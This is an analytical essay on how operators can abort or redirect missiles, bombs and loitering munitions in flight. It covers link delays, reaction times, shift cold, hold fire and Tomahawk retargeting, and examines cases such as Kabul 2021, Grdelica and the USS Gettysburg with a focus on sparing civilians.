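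At the Switchblade's top speed, a video delay of 0.2 seconds means that the missile is nine metres closer to the target than it appears on screen. That matters when the operator has 1.6 seconds, and matters more at night, when the operator has half a second, but the delay is small compared with the four-second cutoff. For a munition that a soldier controls by direct radio from a few kilometres away, delay takes up a minor part of the time available, as long as the link holds through the dive.

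A satellite link can shorten this time. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the one-way delay for military drones flown over the horizon at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds. The delay affects both the video sent to the pilot and the command sent back, so it totals 0.5 to 2 seconds. Over such a link, the operator of a missile with the Switchblade's speed and cutoff would have at most about 1.1 seconds instead of 1.6. With the longest delay, the operator could not stop the strike even by reacting instantly.

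Thirtyacre took his range from a 2005 Dutch report, and newer satellites orbit much lower, which shortens the signal's trip. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) describes a drone carrying a small Starlink terminal. It says Starlink round trips often take less than 50 milliseconds, although the terminal has to switch satellites frequently. The MQ-9 Reaper, the main American armed drone, has tested an upgraded satellite link. Its test manager, Major Ryan Nastase, says in Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM* that the upgrade cuts the delay "by a factor of 10", but he gives no starting figure. If that factor applied to the whole of Thirtyacre's range, the one-way delay would be 25 to 100 milliseconds, about the same as for the civilian drones.

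| Link | Video delay | Command delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial 5G, small drone | 0.08 s | 0.10 s round trip | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Private 5G, small drone | 0.04 s | 0.07 s round trip | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi, small drone | 0.17 s | 0.03 s | *AirSwarm* |
| Satellite, military drone (2005 estimate) | 0.25–1.0 s | 0.25–1.0 s | Thirtyacre |

Thirtyacre also tested the effect of delay on 29 experienced fighter pilots, who fought 348 simulated dogfights against a computer-controlled aircraft. He added delays between their controls and their aircraft, and scored each fight from −1, the worst position, to 1, directly behind the enemy. A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 in fights that began at high speed. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or stopped short of it, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their airspeed.

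In a dogfight, a pilot makes many small corrections, each of which depends on seeing the result of the one before, so delay impairs all of them. A wave-off is one command, after which the autopilot flies the pull-out, so the delay matters only once. Thirtyacre's results apply more to an operator who steers the munition by hand in the final seconds, which the Army's notices also allow. That operator may be busy compensating for the delay when a bystander appears.

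*UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) describes another civilian experiment, in which software rather than an operator interpreted a drone's video. A computer received the video over Wi-Fi, recognised hand gestures and sent the drone a matching command. The whole loop, from sending the video to the drone moving, took about 150 milliseconds, including 22 to 35 for gesture recognition. With delays that short, nearly all of a budget of several seconds would be left for the operator's own decision. Software would find that decision harder to take over, because judging whether someone is a civilian is far more difficult than recognising a gesture from a fixed set.

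### Noticing and deciding

Psychologists have studied for decades how quickly people can cancel an action they have already started. In the usual experiment, the stop-signal task, a volunteer presses a key as fast as possible when a shape appears on a screen, for example one key for a square and another for a circle. On some trials a tone sounds just after the shape, and the volunteer must not press anything. People nearly always hold back when the tone comes early, but nearly always press the key anyway when it comes late.

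Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, explained this as a race. The shape starts a "go" process that ends in a key press. The tone starts a separate "stop" process. If the stop process finishes first, the finger stays still, and if the go process finishes first, the press happens as though there had been no tone. When the tone comes at time d after the shape, the stop process takes S, and the go process takes G, which varies from trial to trial, then

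chance of pressing anyway = chance that G < d + S

A successful stop leaves nothing to measure, so researchers use the formula to work out how long stopping takes. Suppose a volunteer still presses the key on 40 percent of the trials in which the tone comes 0.25 seconds after the shape, and that the fastest 40 percent of presses on trials without a tone take less than 0.47 seconds. The stop process must therefore finish about 0.47 seconds after the shape appears, and S is 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22 seconds. In healthy young adults, S is usually 0.2 to 0.25 seconds.

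In 1958 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a point at which a person is irrevocably committed to an action, after a period of gradually growing commitment. *The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) takes its title from him and reviews later work on when an action becomes impossible to cancel.

A strike has the same structure as the race, in that the dive runs to its end unless the stop comes first. The main difference is that the dive's duration is nearly fixed once it has begun, while the time the operator takes varies a great deal. If the operator can first recognise a person at 250 metres, with the Switchblade at top speed and a video delay of 0.1 seconds, the chance of stopping the strike is the chance that the operator notices and decides within 1.5 seconds.

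Using the laboratory's 0.22 seconds in that sum would overstate the operator's spare time, because the stop-signal task doesn't include judging whether to stop. The volunteer knows that a tone may come, hears it clearly and knows it can mean only one thing. The operator is waiting for something that may not happen in a hundred attacks, and when it does, it appears as a few pixels at the edge of a shaking picture. Those pixels might be a woman with a bag or a second fighter, and working out which probably takes most of the time.

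The action also differs, because the volunteer only has to avoid pressing a key, while an operator waving off a munition has to do something new, such as pulling back on the joystick. The laboratory task is closer to an earlier moment, when the operator is about to order the attack, somebody walks into the picture, and the operator only has to hold back. About 0.22 seconds is a fair estimate of the fastest anyone could do that. Once the order has been given, that figure is only a minimum, and the true time could easily be several times longer.

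Two features of the problem do carry over. In both cases, a stop that starts slightly too late fails completely, however hard the person tried, and the action goes ahead by default. The Army's notices require that after the operator has chosen a target in the final phase, "no further operator input shall be required". This frees the operator from steering, so they can use the dive to look for bystanders, but it also means that hesitating past the cutoff has the same effect as choosing to strike.

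Designers could reverse that default by making the operator keep confirming the attack until the cutoff, so that even a brief hesitation would stop it. Some strikes would then fail because the operator's hand slipped or the picture froze for a second, and an army would probably not accept that against a tank that is shooting back.

An easier remedy is to make some of the decisions before the dive. If a crew agrees beforehand to wave off whenever a new person appears near the target, the operator only has to notice that someone is there, not judge who it is. That rule would cause some unnecessary wave-offs. An operator with ten minutes of battery left can circle and look again, but one with a minute left would probably lose the missile.

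## Diverting missiles and bombs already in flight

A missile or bomb lands within a minute or so of its release, and the most a crew can do is redirect it elsewhere, where the warhead will usually still explode. To call off an attack, the crew must therefore quickly find a place where the explosion will do no harm.

### Moving the laser spot

Aircrews call diverting a weapon in flight "shift cold". Schmitt and King, two specialists in the law of war, write on the legal website Just Security that the phrase does not appear in official American doctrine. The Pentagon's term is "post-launch abort", which covers any deliberate act that makes a precision weapon miss after release. American and allied crews have diverted weapons in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli Air Force also uses the practice.

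Diverting a weapon in flight works mainly with laser-guided weapons. The guiding laser may be on the aircraft that fired, on another aircraft, or in the hands of a soldier on the ground. Its operator diverts the weapon by moving the laser spot onto empty ground, which is called "shifting cold".

The crew has to drag the laser spot away from the people they want to spare while keeping it in the seeker's view. If they switched the laser off, the weapon would have nothing to steer by and would continue along roughly its last course, landing near those people. The same can happen if the spot jumps too far, because the seeker sees only a limited patch of ground.

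Paveway bombs, laser-guided rockets and most Hellfires, the small missiles that American drones usually carry, can all be diverted like this. Satellite-guided bombs generally can't be, and neither can the Longbow version of the Hellfire. *AGM-114 Hellfire*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Longbow as a fire-and-forget missile with its own radar seeker, in service since 1998.

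Schmitt and King put flight times at under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon, release altitude and distance. A longer flight gives civilians more time to enter the target area, but also gives the crew more time to respond. If civilians appear during a short flight, the crew may be unable to do anything about it.

To divert a weapon, the crew also needs live video, unobstructed by cloud and detailed enough to show a person, and has to know what is on the ground at the new impact point. Someone with the authority to give up the target has to decide, and that person may not be the one aiming the laser. In Schmitt and King's example, a drone's camera picks up the civilians and a pilot steers the bomb, so the warning has to reach the pilot while the bomb falls.

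The decision to divert a weapon is easy when the target is minor and in the middle of a desert. It is much harder in a town, where any spot the crew picks may have people in it. Planners with enough time can choose a safe impact point in advance, but crews chasing a moving car usually haven't had that time.

The American manual on close air support calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and tells planners not to present it to decision makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. This advice is sensible because a commander who hears that the missile can always be diverted may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused, and the diversion may then fail.

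### The latest moment for a shift cold

Crews get their detailed instructions on shift cold in documents that are typically classified, so there is no public counterpart to the Switchblade's four seconds. Simple mechanics gives a rough idea. If a weapon accelerates sideways at a constant rate a for the t seconds it has left, it lands about

distance moved = ½at²

from its original aim point. Suppose that a small missile can manage 2 g, or about 20 metres per second squared, and a heavy bomb only a quarter of that. These are assumptions chosen for illustration, not published performance figures.

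| Time left when the weapon starts to turn | Small missile | Heavy bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 40 m | 10 m |
| 4 s | 160 m | 40 m |
| 6 s | 360 m | 90 m |
| 10 s | 1,000 m | 250 m |

Because the time is squared, a crew that waits until half the time has gone can move the weapon only a quarter as far.

A crew also has to divert a heavy bomb further than a Hellfire, because its warhead is larger. A Hellfire's warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds, while some Paveways are 2,000-pound bombs. If 100 metres is far enough for the missile, the diversion takes about 3.2 seconds. If the bomb has to land 300 metres away, it takes about 11 seconds. In a 30-second fall, the bomb's crew would have to notice the civilians, decide to divert, and start moving the laser spot within the first 19 seconds.

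Drone crews usually work over a satellite link, which can add a delay of half a second to two seconds. Under these assumptions, the cutoff for diverting a Hellfire fired from a drone would be four or five seconds before impact, about the same as for a Switchblade. The Hellfire is more agile, but its higher speed and the link delay mostly offset that advantage.

### Two diversions that militaries made public

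The best-documented successful diversion took place near Shaddadi, Syria, on 9 September 2015. A coalition drone had released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint when a motorcycle carrying civilians approached. According to the US Defense Department, quoted in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*, the crew found an empty field nearby and steered the weapon into it. The account doesn't include how many seconds were left before impact.

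In 2014, the Israeli military released a video from its July campaign in Gaza. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact After They See Civilians* (2014) describes it as apparently showing a missile, already on its way to a suspected militant, turn aside after civilians entered the area. Someone in the video says they will wait for the last second. If the translation is accurate, the crew knew about the civilians and delayed the decision to divert for as long as it could. Waiting that long is risky because the missile covers the remaining distance so quickly.

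Both accounts come from the forces that fired the weapons. Israel published its video while it was under heavy criticism for civilian deaths in Gaza, and the American account also reflects well on the crew. Neither fact is a reason to doubt that the events happened, and shift cold clearly can work. But militaries choose which videos to release, so two successes are almost no evidence of how often a crew tries to divert a weapon and fails.

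### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Failures tend to become public in a different way. During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul that the military believed was carrying explosives. The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. The three men killed included Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike". The military stood by its account for more than two weeks, then admitted, after journalists had investigated, that everyone killed was a civilian.

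The drone crew had time to see that children were present before the strike. According to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians* (2021), the operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, during which a man got out of the car, a child was parking it, and other children were in the car and the courtyard.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. The New York Times' *Video Footage Showed at Least 1 Child Near Site* (2021) reports that the surveillance video showed at least one child about two minutes before launch. Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless you were looking for one. He attributed the strike to a series of errors, including the failure to notice that child. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that he found no criminal negligence.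 He recommended no disciplinary action.

Two minutes is much longer than any time in the table above, and at that point the crew only had to hold fire, not divert a missile. The crew lacked an observer who was looking for children as hard as the others were looking for a bomb.

CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned the military after the launch that civilians were probably in the area, but only seconds before impact. That would not have been enough time to relay the warning to the laser operator and turn the missile. Even with an earlier warning, the crew would have had to find an empty spot in a crowded residential district.

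The public record on this is still incomplete. The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 pages of an earlier military investigation, and JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) notes that they were partly redacted.

### Steering away by wire, fibre or radio

Other missiles are steered directly by the person who fired them. With the American TOW anti-tank missile, the gunner keeps the crosshairs on the target. The launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections along thin wires that unspool behind it (newer versions use radio). To call off the shot, the gunner moves the crosshairs away from the target.

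A TOW flies low and nearly flat, so the gunner can steer it into the ground short of the target almost at once by moving the sight down slightly. This makes it one of the easier missiles to stop late in its flight, as long as no friendly forces are ahead of the launcher. The missile takes about 20 seconds to reach its maximum range of 3.75 kilometres.

The gunner's view is the weak point, because a sight on the launcher shows the target no larger at the end of the flight than at the beginning. Spike, a family of missiles from the Israeli company Rafael, addresses this with a camera in the missile's nose. A thin optical fibre, or a radio link in some longer-range versions, carries the picture back to the operator and commands out to the missile. The operator's view improves as the missile closes in, so a bystander who was invisible at launch may be recognisable halfway through the flight.

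Spike can also work as a fire-and-forget missile. The gunner locks it onto the target before launch and can then take cover, which may save the gunner's life. The option to steer the missile in flight does little to protect bystanders if the gunner is no longer watching the picture.

### Grdelica, 12 April 1999

A camera in a bomb's nose does not guarantee that the crew can divert it in time. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia, on a line that NATO regarded as a supply route for Serbian forces in Kosovo. It used an AGM-130, a rocket-boosted bomb that sends television pictures to the aircraft, where a crew member steers it by radio. A passenger train ran onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air, and the bomb hit the train.

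The next day General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the crew had seen a flash of movement "with less than a second to go" and could not dump the bomb, as quoted in Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* No steerable weapon could have got clear of the train in that time.

That figure did not hold up well. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN war crimes court, set up a committee to review the bombing campaign. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* considers an analysis by Ekkehard Wenz, a German researcher, who argued that NATO's released video ran several times faster than real time, so the crew would have had longer to react than it suggested. The committee concluded that, even on Wenz's estimate, the person steering the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

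If the AGM-130 could turn about as well as the heavy bomb in the table, it would have needed 6.3 seconds to land 100 metres away, leaving roughly one second to notice the train, understand what it was, and decide. A quicker-turning weapon would have left perhaps three. The crew member was also concentrating on an aim point on the bridge, and at the start of the available time a train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour would have been more than 150 metres from the bridge. It is hard to blame anybody for missing it. But somebody could have checked the line for trains before the launch, and Wenz's correction makes Clark's account look too generous to the crew.

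The second bomb is much harder to excuse. The bridge was still standing, so the crew came round again, chose an aim point at the other end and fired. Clark said smoke had covered the bridge by the time this bomb got close, and the train had slid forward after the first impact. The second bomb also hit the train. The Australian Civil-Military Centre's *Grdelica train bombing* (2024), a teaching case on the law of war, gives at least ten dead and 15 injured. Amnesty cites reports of at least 12 dead.

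By then the crew knew that a train was on or near the bridge, and was under no time pressure until it fired again. It could have flown home. The tribunal's committee thought that the first bomb did not warrant an investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second, but still agreed not to recommend an investigation.

### "Hold fire" and "cease fire"

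Ships and ground batteries that shoot at aircraft face the same problem, except that the people in danger are often on their own side. American air defence has separate orders for stopping. After "cease fire", the crew launches nothing more at the target but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to the intercept. After "hold fire", the emergency order, the crew must stop launching and also try to keep missiles already in flight from hitting.

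Cease fire and hold fire are separate orders because a cease fire is often routine. A commander may just want to save ammunition when two missiles are already on their way to one target, and stopping those two would be a mistake. If the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft, only a hold fire, which also stops missiles in flight, helps the crew.

Whether a hold fire can succeed depends on the missile. The SM-2, a US Navy anti-aircraft missile, receives course updates from the ship. In the final phase, most versions home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. The ship can therefore stop guiding the missile. Some missiles, but not all, can also be ordered to destroy themselves.

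An accident in a test showed that a ship can stop an interceptor in flight. On 22 June 2017 the Navy fired an SM-3, a missile for shooting down ballistic missiles, at a practice target. A sailor wrongly marked the target as friendly in the ship's combat system, and the interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). Self-destruction would have been the correct response if the target had been a friendly aircraft.

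### The USS Gettysburg

The opposite mistake happened seven years later. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew mistook two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired an SM-2 at each, about a minute apart. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile destroyed it. The second jet survived.

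Early reports did not establish whether the ship had stopped the second missile. Fox News (2024) reported that the Navy was examining whether the crew had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, when the Navy published its investigation, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact".

The investigation suggests that the missile missed rather than being deactivated. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners to outrun it. The crew saw its rocket motor burn out, and the missile then passed one to two plane-lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They then saw it explode in the water. The idea that the missile was deactivated may have come from the motor burning out, but an SM-2's motor normally burns out early and the missile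 coasts the rest of the way. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), calls the event a "near miss".

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators' finding that the battle watch captain, who stood in for the admiral commanding the carrier's group of ships, gave no order to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had finished flying long before then. Someone aboard the Gettysburg could still have cut the guidance without an order, but nothing in the published accounts supports that, although the public version of the investigation has redactions. The missile most likely just missed.

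There was a chance to stop the attack on the second jet. At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the Gettysburg had marked as a missile. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The second jet's crew saw the first missile explode, then saw another launch towards them. A cease fire between the launches would have protected them. Once the second missile was in the air, only a hold fire or an order to break off that engagement could have helped.

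Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stepped in to prevent the firing on the second jet. Under the Navy's "command by negation", the ship in charge of such a group's air defence acts on its own judgement unless the admiral or his watch captain overrules it. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the Gettysburg's type, explained this arrangement in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the investigation came out. He wrote that either man could have stopped the engagement with a word, and that someone on the carrier did say over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise. His sources had only partial knowledge, but the investigators also found that calls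 to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

Command by negation makes sense against missiles that arrive in a minute or two, since the ship can't wait for permission, but it also means that silence counts as consent. The system for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, the data network had been dropping out, and the watch teams had trained together too little, so the people who knew that the jets were friendly were not the people with the firing keys. An abort function is worth little then unless somebody who has doubts can use it or get the attention of somebody who can.

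## Changing the target in flight

A drone crew that shifts a Hellfire cold, steering it away from its target, has a few seconds to find an empty field. A ship's crew that launches a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, may have much longer to change its mind. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) lists a range of 1,600 kilometres, a flight of almost two hours at roughly 880 kilometres an hour. In that time the target may drive away, an earlier missile may destroy it, or a more urgent target may appear elsewhere. In-flight retargeting lets a headquarters send the missile to a different target.

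### The Tactical Tomahawk

Controllers could not redirect early Tomahawk missiles after launch. Block IV, also called the Tactical Tomahawk, entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Tomahawk* (2025), controllers can switch the missile to any of 15 preprogrammed alternate targets or redirect it to any other GPS coordinates. The missile can circle over an area while it waits for a target to appear, and it has a camera for checking damage. The newest version, Block V, can also be retargeted in flight.

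On its first test flight, the Tactical Tomahawk covered 550 miles and demonstrated a change of target on the way, according to NAVAIR's *Tactical Tomahawk Takes Flight*. As a precaution, aircraft that could take over its guidance flew alongside.

Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk* describes a 2015 test in which the destroyer USS Gridley launched a Tomahawk that took a photograph, sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave the missile a new aim point on an island off southern California, which it hit. The Navy and Raytheon, the missile's maker, wanted to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect several missiles at once, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*. Both accounts rely on Raytheon's announcement.

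A Tomahawk controller sees much less than a Switchblade operator. The Navy describes the missile's camera as a way to assess damage, and in the 2015 test it sent a photograph. A controller with only a photograph is unlikely to notice a bus pulling up outside the target. Controllers therefore retarget a Tomahawk mostly in response to information from other sources, such as a report that the target has moved.

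Because the missile accepts any coordinates, a controller could in principle abort an attack by using the same message to send the missile into the sea. NAVAIR doesn't list this as a use. Captain Robert Novak, who managed the programme when the missile entered service, stressed flexibility in choosing targets. DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet* gives the example of a missile that circles while it waits for a more valuable target.

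### From a new target to a new course

Before a missile can be retargeted in flight, someone has to find a new target and check its position, and someone with the authority has to approve the attack. Someone also has to check that a missile has enough fuel to reach the new target and a suitable warhead. A controller then sends the order, and the missile gives up its old target.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot then at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia studied the controller's part of this while the missile was still in development. Their paper *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* breaks the job down into what a controller has to know and do. The new target arrives on the controller's screen by data link, so someone else has already found it. The controller has to choose which missile to send, and what to leave unattacked as a result.

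Their prototype display was a table with a row for each missile and a column for each target. A blank cell meant the missile couldn't switch to that target. A number in brackets showed how much time remained to make the switch.

Simple geometry shows where such a deadline comes from. Suppose a missile has fuel for another R kilometres and the new target is d kilometres away. If the missile flies at speed V and is getting further from the new target at speed c, then

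time left to decide = (R − d) / (V + c)

For example, a missile might have fuel for 900 kilometres, fly 15 kilometres a minute and be 300 kilometres from a new target. If it is circling, c is zero and the controller has 40 minutes to redirect it. If it is flying directly away from the new target, the controller has only 20, because each minute uses 15 kilometres of fuel and adds 15 kilometres to the trip. If it is flying towards the new target, there is no fuel deadline, but it may reach its old target first. The formula leaves out the turn and any detour around air defences.

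An error at any step can send the missile to a place that nobody has assessed, or to the one everybody meant to spare.

| Step | Possible error | Where the missile may go |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Someone mistakes a civilian site for a military one | The civilian site |
| Checking its position | The coordinates are wrong or out of date | Whatever is at those coordinates |
| Approving the attack | The approver doesn't know what is next door | The right target, with civilians nearby |
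| Checking the fuel | The estimate is too generous | Wherever the fuel runs out |
| Sending the order | The controller picks the wrong row or column | Another target on the list |
| Dropping the old target | The order doesn't arrive | The old target |

Position errors are especially hard to catch because a missile flies to wrong coordinates as accurately as to right ones. A mistake of 0.01 degrees of latitude moves the aim point by 1.1 kilometres. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The tribunal committee that reviewed the Grdelica bombing also reviewed this one and noted that the databases meant to catch such mistakes had the embassy in the wrong place. A controller with 20 minutes to redirect a weapon in flight has less chance of catching the same mistake than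 those planners, who chose their target before launch.

The last two rows are more mundane. In Cummings and Guerlain's sample table, two neighbouring targets are labelled T114U-DH and T115U-DH, which a tired person could easily confuse. If the order to switch never reaches the missile, because of jamming for example, the missile continues to its original target. This matters most when the controller is switching targets to spare the first one, so it's essential that the missile confirms the change and that somebody checks the confirmation.

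The 15 stored alternates avoid some of these problems because planners can study them before launch. An operator who selects one can't mistype a digit under pressure, though a planner may have entered a wrong one earlier, and people may have moved into the area since. New coordinates get only as much checking as time allows.

### Supervising eight, twelve and sixteen missiles

The Navy expected that a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles, so it needed to know how many one controller could handle. Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 Navy participants on a simulator with two screens, one showing the missiles and targets on a map and the other showing a table and a chat window for messages from superiors. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them as new targets appeared. New targets came every four minutes at the slow pace and every two minutes at the fast one.

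Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that participants' performance held up with 12 missiles each and fell with 16, at both paces. With 16, participants had hardly any idle time. The researchers add that air traffic controllers also do markedly worse with more than 16 aircraft. At 12 missiles per controller, a strike of 128 missiles would need 11 controllers.

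This is decent evidence that the limit for this particular job is somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles. The participants came from the service that would use the system, but each combination of missile number and pace had only 13 or 14 scores.

The task was also easy in important respects, since the missiles flew themselves and the participants watched no video and never had to judge whether somebody was a civilian. An operator who has to look at every target before a dive has a much more demanding job, so WB Group's claim that one person can control ten Warmates is bolder than a comparison with 12 Tomahawks suggests.

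Other studies give very different limits on how many vehicles one operator can handle. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of self-driving vehicles, reports earlier estimates of 2 to 12 and attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that did not distinguish watching vehicles from intervening. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* separates the two for drones, and found that one experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 but manage the missions of no more than three. The limit of three is probably the relevant one for an abort.

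*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports that many participants in the simulator answered chat messages while an urgent retargeting waited, even though the instructors had told them repeatedly that chat was the least important task. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert to retarget, and those people scored worse overall. The correlation was about 0.29, so chattiness accounted for under a tenth of the variation in scores. She calls the analysis exploratory because she hadn't planned it.

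This could ruin an abort, because a message from a superior asking how many targets are left feels like an order, while the missile that needs attention makes no noise. The chat window may also have spoiled part of the experiment. Participants received the questions testing their understanding of the situation through it, and Cummings found no significant difference in their answers between workload levels, although she, Mitchell and Sheridan later reported that awareness fell at 16 missiles. She suspected that the questions were a poor measure, or that answering them distracted people from the situation.

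### When the computer recommends the wrong missile

With so many missiles to compare, one remedy is to let the computer choose. Cummings and Guerlain first tested this on paper with 64 engineering students who had trained for 90 minutes and passed a quiz. Each student picked a missile for a new target twice, once with the plain table and once with symbols that ranked the candidates. Half the students received a briefing with intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

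The students decided faster with the symbols, whether or not the recommendation was right, but they were no more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, which Cummings and Guerlain read as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over contrary evidence.

In the experiment, the students given the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to absorb, which may have made their task harder. Cummings and Guerlain say the test doesn't establish cause and effect.

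They also cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from its study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained users.

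Cummings and Guerlain responded by dividing the task between the computer and a person. The computer would work out which missiles could reach the target, because that can be calculated from their fuel and warheads. The person would then choose among those missiles, with no recommendation on the screen. This takes longer, but the person may have information the computer lacks, such as that one missile's communications are failing. That missile would be a bad choice because operators might not be able to redirect it again.

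Designers can also let the computer act unless an operator objects. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has an automatic mode that gives its operators about 15 seconds to reject a decision to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan partly blame operators having too little time to sort out false targets on a confusing display.

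Asking for a person's approval is safer than offering a veto, but approval can become habitual. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews an experiment in which simulated armed drones proposed plans to their operators. The operators got used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct, and hit more things that weren't targets.

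### Handing a munition to another operator

Retargeting gets more complicated when control of the weapon passes to another operator in flight. The Army already requires that one Switchblade control unit be able to pass a missile to another. In July 2025 General Atomics and AeroVironment transferred control over a longer distance at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. An MQ-9A Reaper released two Switchblade 600s, one with an inert warhead and the other with a live one. A user in the Reaper's ground control station then transferred control to a user on the ground nearer the operational area, according to General Atomics in Seapower's *Release of Smaller Loitering Munition Further Validates Large UAS as Motherships* (2025).

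The main reason for a handover is to extend range. AeroVironment says in ASDNews' *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* that a Switchblade 600 launched from an aircraft at 30,000 feet can travel more than 175 kilometres with a "forward pass", presumably this kind of transfer. The smaller Switchblade 400 can reach about 65 kilometres in the same way, according to TWZ's *Tank-Busting Switchblade 400 Joins AeroVironment’s Family Of Kamikaze Drones*.

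Handing control to an operator close to the target can help with an abort. That operator can use a direct radio link, which avoids the satellite delay that might otherwise use up the last seconds of a dive in which an abort is still possible. They may also be able to see the target area with their own eyes.

The new operator gets the munition late in its flight. The Switchblade 400 flies for up to 35 minutes and can circle for 27 of them at a distance of 20 kilometres, so it needs about eight minutes to get there. At the same speed, it would reach 65 kilometres with about nine minutes left. In that time, the new operator has to find the target on the video and decide whether to attack. If the first operator had doubts, or had already waved off once because there were children in the yard, the new operator needs to know.

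At any moment, there must also be exactly one person who can stop the strike. If each operator thinks the other has control, neither will wave off. The US Air Force was already studying how crews hand drones over to each other in 2006 (Tvaryanas, *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*). Neither company's account of the Yuma flights mentions a wave-off after the transfer, which would have been the most useful thing to test.

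Long-range attack drones in the war in Ukraine have also moved towards live control. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, originally flew to coordinates that its crew loaded before launch, and nobody could stop it afterwards. In 2025 Ukrainian officials began reporting that some had cameras and radio modems that let a distant operator watch the video and steer the drone, even at a moving target such as a train. The operator could also use this control to steer the drone away from a train. However, the public reports are about finding targets, and live control also makes it easier to hit passenger trains deliberately.

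### Does retargeting make it easier to abort?

An attacker who aborts a strike usually loses the weapon. With retargeting, a commander who doubts a target can use the missile on another. That should make commanders quicker to call off doubtful strikes.

Some made-up numbers show how much a second target might lower the risk at which it makes sense to abandon the first. Suppose a commander counts hitting the right target as a gain of 1 and hitting civilians by mistake as a loss of 9. If the only alternative is to dump the missile in the sea, it makes sense to abort once the chance of a mistake exceeds 10 percent. Suppose there is also a second target worth 0.8, with a 2 percent chance of a mistake. Switching to it is worth about 0.6 on average, so it makes sense to abandon the first target once the chance of a mistake there exceeds about 4 percent.

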